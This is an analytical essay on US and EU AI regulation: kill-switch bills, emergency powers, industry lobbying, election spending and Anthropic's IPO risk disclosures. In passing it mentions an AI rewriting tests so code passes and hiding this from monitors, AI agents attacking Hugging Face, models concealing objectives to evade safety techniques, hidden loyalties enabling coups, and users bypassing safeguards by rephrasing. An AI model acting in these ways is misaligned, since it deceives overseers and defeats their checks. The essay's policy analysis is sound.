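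But parts of the Kill Switch Act are much looser than aviation law. One reasonably clear trigger is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this would cover an AI system that is asked to fix faulty code and instead rewrites the tests so that the code passes. If the system also hides the change from the software that monitors it, that is a separate trigger. Neither of these two triggers requires any harm. The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but hardly any large AI system would avoid these triggers for long. The rule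 of proportion limits what the secretary may order after a trivial incident, but the secretary also decides what is proportionate.

The FRONTIER Act handles deception more carefully. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, this counts as a critical safety incident only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

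Review under the Kill Switch Act is also weak in the first days. An order stays in force while the company appeals to the secretary, and the appeal fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. Congress gets a report but no vote. The bill sets no expiry date for an order or for the law itself. The public could not use freedom of information law to see what companies had told the department. None of this is unheard of, and the aviation order had no end date either. But accident investigators published their findings about the 737 MAX, so outsiders could judge whether the grounding was still necessary.

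The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the attack began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The secretary could revise some of the definitions every year. This power might close the gap, but it would also let the secretary widen the law without another vote in Congress.

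A permanent ban is in one respect less drastic than a switch, because Congress would write it in public and no official could turn it on or off at will. But the definition of superintelligence is a problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across many domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than the usual meaning, and a prosecutor might argue that models already on sale meet it. The pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal regulator had rules and a way of reviewing models. A government could therefore prolong the pause by never finishing the rules, or help end it by publishing weak ones.

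Of the five, only MIRI's draft is plainly extraordinary. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022. Anyone who owned more than a handful of advanced AI chips would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. Signatories would also forbid research that makes AI more efficient, since better methods could produce a dangerous system within the limit. The draft allows increasingly severe measures, with force as a last resort, against countries that did not join and kept building. The halt would have no fixed end date, lasting until development could proceed safely. MIRI recognises that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

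None of these proposals has become law. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no movement on the Kennedy or Sanders bills. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. The FRONTIER Act is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The Kill Switch Act is also in committee, though Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

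This is evidence against the second premise. Lieu's bill followed a real break-in by AI agents. In September, senior researchers at a leading company warned that AI could kill everyone. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites polls from that month in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity someday, and half wanted a pause. If fear of extinction reliably overcame legislators' resistance, it should have done so then. Instead, a single senator stopped the mildest bill with a question about prescriptions. A larger disaster might change this.

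### Powers that already exist

A month before Lieu's bill, the government had shown that it could take an AI system offline without a new law. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). According to Anthropic, the government had learned that users could get round one model's safeguards and use it to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. The department lifted the controls later that month.

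Critics of the existential-risk framing can point out that an official used powers meant for something else to shut down a widely used product. But the official's stated reason was hacking, not extinction. Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, worry that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. If they are right, officials could still use cybersecurity, the more effective justification, even if everyone stopped talking about extinction.

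The episode also means that the Kill Switch Act should be compared with the powers officials already have. If they can already stop a model by improvising, a statute with a list of triggers and a route to court might restrain them, but only if it replaced those older powers. Lieu's bill adds a new power without removing any. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. Shutting down a model also restricts the expression of people who use it to write or publish.

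The most direct warning comes from the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, whose *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) argues that growing concern about catastrophic AI threatens to make emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened. He and Lisa Klaassen also complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act does identify who decides, so the complaint about that bill should be that its triggers are too broad. The complaint about what a switch would shut off is stronger, because a hospital, a bank and a student may all depend on the same model, and shutting it down would disrupt all of them. Lieu's bill at least requires officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when they write the rules.

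Older emergency laws may also apply to AI in ways their drafters never considered. Thirty-five American state constitutions have provisions for keeping government going after a disaster, all based on a template the federal government issued at the height of the Cold War. In a 2024 article, Frazier asks how courts should interpret them in an AI emergency. Officials would easily recognise a nuclear attack, but they could argue for months about whether an AI system is out of control.

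### What emergencies do to democracies

American experience gives the third premise some support. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers now give the president almost unlimited discretion, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, after students took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the emergency every year for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency by passing a law, but the president can veto it. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) argues that several of the president's accumulated emergency powers are dangerous and urgently need reform.

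Courts sometimes intervene quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in the name of national survival to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he returned the mills.

Individual cases can support either side, so comparisons across many countries are more useful. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year (a made-up number), the chance in a year of emergency would be 7%, and most emergencies would still not lead to erosion.

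It is also hard to tell how much of the increase the emergencies cause. Governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and economic collapses, any of which might weaken a democracy anyway. A leader who already plans to become a dictator may declare an emergency as a first step, so the plan causes both the emergency and the decline. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but can't remove them, because nobody can measure a leader's intentions. The comparison is consistent with the critics' view but doesn't prove it.

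Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied the design of emergency powers and how governments misuse them. About nine in ten constitutions contain such powers. The easier it was to declare an emergency, the more human rights suffered. They also found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. This surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments used the disasters as a pretext to gain power. Other explanations are possible, such as that badly run countries tend to write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that greater emergency powers make people safer.

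These studies are about emergencies that let a government override the rights of a whole population. An order to one company to switch off one product is much narrower, and there are too few examples of such orders involving AI to study their effects. The findings apply most directly to rule by decree in response to an AI disaster, and least to the FRONTIER Act's audits.

### Companies, citizens and the cost of waiting

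Defenders of AI controls can therefore reply that most of the proposals bind a few very large companies and leave citizens alone. This is largely true of the American bills. The thresholds in the Kill Switch Act exclude nearly every business in the country and anyone who runs a model for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

It isn't entirely correct, though. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to cut off any account, user or pattern of use that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or just of a breach of the law or the company's terms of service. After an incident, the secretary could order them to do so. A journalist cut off this way would have no right of appeal under the bill, because only the company has one. Legislators could fix this by deleting a few lines, and the critics' argument should lead people to look for clauses like it.

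The reply may also become less true over time. The Kill Switch Act measures a system by the market price of the computing that went into it. If that price halved, a system that once cost $150 million to develop would cost $75 million and fall outside the law, though it would be just as capable. Eventually a small firm might be able to build a dangerous system, and later a few people with rented chips. Controlling the largest companies would then no longer be enough, and the world would look more like the one in Bostrom's paper. MIRI's researchers want to restrict research and chips partly to prevent this. In effect, they would accept severe limits on a small group of people now so that governments never have a reason to watch everyone.

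David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024, thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Mattila, a sceptic of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, interviewed him in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Krueger calls for enforceable international limits on what AI can do, with the United States and China doing most of the enforcing, and suggests that the most robust way to stop the AI race is to stop making advanced AI chips.

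The two sides in Mattila's title are closer on this proposal than they first seem. Very few factories can make such chips, so a halt would need inspectors at those factories but hardly any surveillance of the public. Someone who fears a power grab therefore has good reason to prefer it to a panopticon. But a halt would also stop the supply of chips for medicine and science, and somebody would have to decide when production could restart. These drawbacks are small if Krueger is right about the odds. If the danger is one in a thousand, they are probably far too large to justify a halt, and the two sides would have to go back to arguing about how likely the danger is.

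Another reply is that refusing moderate powers now may lead to much harsher ones after a disaster. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. Legislators who write a law in calmer times can hold hearings and add safeguards. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the British government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly. Parliament can consider it alongside the rest of a cybersecurity bill.

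Frazier's warning is the natural answer. Officials could use a power created before a disaster even if no disaster occurs, and they may get used to it. Whether it is better to act early depends on the quality of the law, and the timing of Lieu's bill is not reassuring. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which may help explain why the bill's triggers are loose and why it does not cover the attack itself.

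### Tyranny as a risk of AI

The last reply is that the tyranny critics fear is itself a reason for control. On this view, permanent tyranny is an existential risk, and advanced AI might make it much more likely if nobody restrains the people who build and command it, so a government doesn't avoid that risk by leaving AI alone. The introduction to a Clearer Thinking podcast episode with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, includes the question of why superintelligence would bring its controllers an unprecedented concentration of power.

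*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could help someone seize power. Anyone who attempts this today needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that protection. The paper describes three dangers. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader rather than to the law. A company executive or an engineer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and the civil service later adopt. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of US presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations.

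No coup of this kind has happened yet, and the argument depends on AI systems reliable enough to replace an army or a bureaucracy. But the mechanism is clear, and it doesn't require those systems to disobey anyone.

The existential-risk framing supports some controls and counts against others. Davidson and colleagues want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and several institutions with access to the strongest models so that none has a monopoly. The FRONTIER Act's independent auditors could do some of the checks for hidden loyalties. A single secret national project would create the monopoly they fear, even if its purpose was to prevent extinction. Any decision rule that counts tyranny as well as extinction has to weigh that danger against whatever safety the project provides.

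A kill switch could help stop a coup or help carry one out. A court or legislature might need one to shut down a president's AI systems during an attempted coup, but the Kill Switch Act gives the switch to a secretary in the president's own cabinet. A president who planned to stay in office illegally could have the secretary shut down every large model except the one the government was using, and the companies would have to comply while they waited for a court to rule. If an order lapsed after a week unless a judge renewed it, the government could still stop a runaway system at once, but the switch would be far less useful in a coup.

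## Does the framing serve companies and states that already hold power?

A president who could switch off every AI model except the government's own would have gained from the fear of AI, whether or not the fear was justified. Many critics think that AI companies gain from it too, and that some of them encourage it for that reason. The critics include people who want much stricter regulation and people who want hardly any, and they often run together three claims:

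1. Companies promote the fear of extinction on purpose, because it is good for business.
2. Companies benefit from the fear, whether or not they mean to.
3. The fear gives states and armed forces a reason to take control of AI.

Proving that companies deliberately use the framing to their advantage would take internal messages, insider testimony, or at least behaviour that makes little sense if executives believe their own warnings. Whether companies benefit, regardless of motive, depends on who gained and who lost from the laws, contracts and investment that followed the warnings. Showing that the framing serves states would take cases in which officials justified taking control of AI by citing the danger to humanity, rather than hacking or competition with China.

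### How fear could pay

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives have found a new way to respond to evidence of harm, which is to talk about catastrophes that might happen one day. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. Cigarette companies used an older method. In December 1953, the heads of several American firms met in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful and decided to call for more research, a tactic other industries later copied. Even the nuclear industry, Kayser-Bril points out, always played down the risk of disaster.

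Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, notes that in 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, within seconds, praised the companies' voluntary rules. Some months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He thinks a secret meeting like the one in 1953 is possible, but that executives more probably saw that the extinction story worked and kept telling it.

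He cites as evidence of bad faith that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. This is a fair complaint about Elon Musk, who started an AI company that year. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the letter calling for a pause. They signed the one-sentence statement in May, which didn't ask anyone to stop.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that warning about extinction benefits AI companies in two ways. He expected the warning to lead to little more than vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would not burden the companies much. It also advertises their products, because a technology powerful enough to end the world seems worth buying. A government that believes the warning may also decide that China must not develop the technology first, and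 so invest heavily and regulate lightly. Calo knows many signatories of the May statement and thinks most of them are sincere, so his argument is mainly that companies benefit, not that they are lying.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, add that superintelligence is a comfortable subject for a business, because profits continue if AI remains controllable and nobody will be left to worry about them if it doesn't. This argument overlooks the losses a company can face well before any extinction, since a frightened government can order it to withdraw a product and a frightened insurer can refuse to cover that product.

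Academic writing on existential risk has mostly ignored the question of who benefits, which is a real gap. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers found through a database search in September 2024, and only one explicitly discussed the interests and power of the large technology companies. They also say that the narrative of catastrophe is producing "political lock-in effects", but their examples are weak. Von der Leyen's speech and Yoshua Bengio's appointment to help draft an EU code of practice created few commitments, and California's governor vetoed the bill they cite.

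Bareis and colleagues also say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to reconcile with what Andreessen and Vance have said. Vance complained in 2025 of "hand-wringing about safety", and Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI poses an existential risk.

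Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, compared the campaign for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks some supporters of AI regulation are sincere, like the Baptists, but that the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

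He is describing regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to benefit the firms they are meant to restrain. If a licence to develop AI required tests and security measures that cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half of its revenue. The large company might welcome the law despite the cost, because the start-up would have to close. The law could also make everyone safer, so a rule that results from capture can still be good policy.

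Andreessen and AlgorithmWatch's Kayser-Bril both accuse the companies of exploiting fear, but Andreessen thinks the fear makes regulation too strong, while Kayser-Bril thinks it keeps regulation weak. The charge can't be tested if any lobbying counts as proof of it, so it helps to set out in advance how companies would behave under each explanation.

| Explanation | What companies would do |
|---|---|
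| They use fear to keep out rivals | Support strict licences and oppose exemptions for small firms |
| They use fear to put off regulation | Warn in public, make voluntary promises and oppose binding rules |
| They believe their warnings | Support binding rules on dangerous systems, and keep warning when it costs them something |

### What the companies lobbied for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable AI systems, which is what Andreessen's bootlegger would want. A month later, Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported on documents showing that the company had worked to weaken European rules while publicly calling for stronger ones. According to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), OpenAI repeatedly told officials during 2022 that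 general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", a label that brings strict transparency and human oversight duties.

OpenAI's lobbying looks more like an attempt to delay regulation than to build a cartel. But it took place before the extinction statement existed, so the statement can't have been a cover for it at the time. The final AI Act did not label general-purpose systems high risk by default, but it did create separate duties for them, with extra ones for the most powerful. Talk of catastrophe therefore did not spare the largest developers from European law, if that was its purpose.

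A better test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, requiring developers to test them for catastrophic dangers and making developers liable for some of the harm. While legislators were debating the bill, Fortune (2024) reported a worry that AI regulation would serve a few companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, at the expense of competition.

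Most of those companies opposed the bill. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. But Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill (The Nation, 2024). In a letter published by CCIA (2024), another trade group, an industry coalition asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, warning that it would help other countries dominate AI. Newsom vetoed it in September.

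Andreessen could reply that SB 1047 offered nothing to "bootleggers", the companies that stand to profit from regulation, because it would have bound the largest companies and spared most start-ups. (Its opponents disputed this, and said it would also hurt open-source developers.) But that reply would concede much of his charge, because SB 1047 was the most prominent bill that fear of catastrophe had produced in America. If it didn't protect the large companies, that fear had not yet led to a cartel.

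OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with sincere belief. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported his aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should handle biological and nuclear dangers as matters of national security. The company cited its voluntary commitments to the White House and warned that developers might leave California. Opposing a bill doesn't prove bad faith, since some bills are bad. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who made the related point that the companies' opposition didn't prove this bill was good. There is also a sensible case for one national law instead of fifty different ones. But Congress had passed no comprehensive law a year later, so a federal-only policy meant relying mostly on voluntary commitments.

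California's next attempt, SB 53, required much less. Large developers have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. When Newsom signed it in September 2025, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said it filled a gap left by the federal government.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before the governor signed it. The company said the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and a California State Senate press release also described it as turning voluntary commitments into law. A company gives up little by supporting a law it already obeys, and it gains if the law imposes costs on less careful rivals. But Anthropic also argued that, without a law, competition would tempt laboratories to cut back on safety. A company that feared its own technology would make the same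 argument, so the endorsement is consistent with both self-interest and real concern.

Two trade groups, CTA and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill SB 53*. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed itself to both, so under this proposal the law would have added little to its duties. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, whereas a company trying to crush start-ups would want the law to cover them. Anthropic supported such exemptions too.

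The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they meet the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025 (Bloomberg, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). OpenAI had just said it would sign, partly to expand in Europe (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). Google and Anthropic signed later. But ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* lists both Google and Meta among the companies that wanted the EU to delay the Act for two years.

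European governments and the European Parliament agreed in 2026 to weaken the EU's AI Act. CCIA thought they should have gone further, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that critics see the changes as giving in to lobbyists, while others see an attempt to protect citizens without driving developers away.

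Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, yet the company fought SB 1047 and has resisted European rules at least as hard as OpenAI has. Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, which don't sell advanced AI models, also asked for the two-year delay. Companies evidently oppose regulation for ordinary commercial reasons, whether or not they warn of extinction. So OpenAI's lobbying shows that it wanted lighter rules, but not that it warned of extinction to get them.

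### Money in elections

AI companies, executives and investors also tried to influence who would write the federal rules. Donors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and Andreessen gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry ahead of the November 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

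The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million to promote rapid development and lighter regulation. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) said such groups aimed to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accused two groups in the network of using shell companies to hide how they spent their money.

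A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a law on AI safety.

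So the industry has no single strategy. Leading the Future's spending doesn't fit Andreessen's theory, because a cartel would want regulation. It fits the theory that companies want to delay regulation, though the network can do that without mentioning extinction. Anthropic's money is again consistent with both belief and self-interest. Andreessen also has a financial interest in the argument, because his firm makes money if start-ups escape expensive rules. Campaign Legal Center names him among the donors.

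The spending bought less than many people expected. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to closely contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs and "maybe kill us all". After the vote, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by the groups had lost. Candidates lose for many reasons, but if Claypool is right, fear of AI had become a political problem for the part of the industry that wanted less regulation.

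### A warning to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the filing for its initial public offering. The company told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

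Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make misalignment harder to measure. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

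Executives can say almost anything in an interview, but investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The State of AI argues that this makes the warning in Anthropic's filing more meaningful than the company's earlier ones, which had done it little harm and had helped its brand. This is partly right, because a company that had invented the danger would be taking a risk by repeating the claim in a legal document just as it was asking people for money.

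But companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because an investor who loses money can't easily complain about a risk that the prospectus described. Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so lawyers would have been nervous about leaving that risk out. The length of the risk section proves very little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but also 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

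The warnings may also help to sell Anthropic's shares. In their letter to investors, the founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety.

Anthropic's position on safety also has disadvantages for the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, notes that the company expects its views might bring closer scrutiny or disproportionate regulation. Anthropic had some reason to expect this. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology because it would not let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department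 of War then designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

A company that cared only about profit would probably have given way. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, not extinction, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for some of its principles than that its executives believe AI could kill everyone. The clearest evidence of belief comes from people who have given something up. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to The State of AI, the company's reputation for safety had attracted him to it, so his case is also evidence that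 the reputation helps it recruit.

### Safety and the armed forces

Critics of military AI think talk of catastrophe has already helped governments lower their standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers have adopted the terms of safety engineering and emptied them of meaning.

Safety engineers start with a threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Engineers then translate thresholds into requirements for particular machines. One common scale grades safety devices, such as emergency valves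 in chemical plants, by how often they may fail when needed, from at most once in 10,000 times at the highest level to once in ten at the lowest.

Engineers show that a system meets its threshold by writing a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use the same term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The companies give no failure rate and don't define a catastrophe. Testing for these dangers also provides little evidence that a model is fit for a particular military job, because a model that passes every test might still mistake an ambulance for a rocket launcher one time in fifty.

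They see the effects in the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to determine how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. It studied broad capabilities instead of applying established military standards, and it ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation. The Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, had warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operations.

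The argument about standards is convincing, since nobody would certify an aircraft by testing how well it solved puzzles. The argument about the cause is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West blame both the supposed arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks, but people who fear losing a race want the army to adopt AI quickly, while those who fear extinction usually want everyone to slow down. Vance dismissed safety altogether when he argued for building faster. The break-in at Hugging Face has also made it harder to call the danger from autonomous agents speculative.

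The two fears combine when somebody argues that AI is so dangerous that America must build it first, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in 2024. Anthropic's record is mixed. It refused to allow the Department of War two uses of its models, but the military had relied heavily on those models. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the department said in June 2026 it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the dispute. A reputation for safety may have made it easier for officials to adopt the models, though nobody has shown that it did.

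There is little sign that fear of extinction has led the American government to take control of AI companies. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models was about hacking. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly alerted the White House after getting one model to reveal software flaws by rephrasing a question. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models, so its motives were unclear. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said competing models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal in any model built to write secure code.

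The companies' talk of national security probably invited such intervention more than talk of extinction did. In 2024 OpenAI told California to leave AI's worst dangers to federal bodies, including the defence and intelligence agencies. A year later Lehane compared state regulation to hampering the aerospace industry during the Space Race. Such language helps the companies resist state legislatures, but it also gives federal security officials a reason to take charge. In its filing, Anthropic mentions nationalisation as a possible risk to its investors.

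### When a motive is evidence

The obvious reply to all these charges is that a warning can be both profitable and true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A reader who commented on Calo's article suggested that the signatories might want people to believe in the danger because they believe in it themselves and think no company can solve the problem alone. That would also explain why executives warn about AI and keep building it. Each may expect that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful, a belief that is convenient for executives but could still be true.

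A motive does matter when people have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A scientist with nothing to gain would warn you 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. Her warning should raise your estimate to about 47%. An executive who profits from sounding important would also warn you 80% of the time if it were dangerous, but 60% of the time if it were safe. His warning should raise your estimate only to about 13%. If he would say the same thing in either case, his warning should not change your estimate.

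A profit motive can make an executive's warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. The warning would make danger less likely only if the executive were more likely to warn people about safe systems than about dangerous ones. A profit motive weakens reassurance in the same way when it comes from people who sell AI or invest in start-ups that would prefer not to be regulated.

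Evidence that outsiders can check needs less discounting for a company's motives. The records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would support the same conclusions whatever OpenAI hoped to gain from publicity. But companies choose many of the tests on their models, and they decide what to publish unless a law requires more. An executive's motives matter most when only the company holds the evidence, which is a good reason to want incident reports, outside auditors and protection for employees who speak up.

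A company's motives also deserve more attention when it recommends a remedy than when it describes a danger. OpenAI may have been right in 2024 that federal agencies know more than California about biological weapons. But it didn't follow that California should leave the matter to Congress, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing that it should.

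## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Warnings about extinction might do harm by crowding out other subjects, whatever AI companies intend by them. Critics raised this objection within weeks of the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

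### What the argument assumes

Three academics in Montreal and a vice president at Google made a fuller version of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas et al., Noema magazine, 2023). They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between them. Public debate also tends to gather around a few subjects, because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If extinction takes up a large share of the attention, money and legislative time, less will be left for surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the treatment of workers.

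Richards and colleagues deny that extinction from AI belongs among society's highest priorities, though they don't want research on it to stop. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which could also kill everyone but is so unlikely that governments spend relatively little on preventing it.

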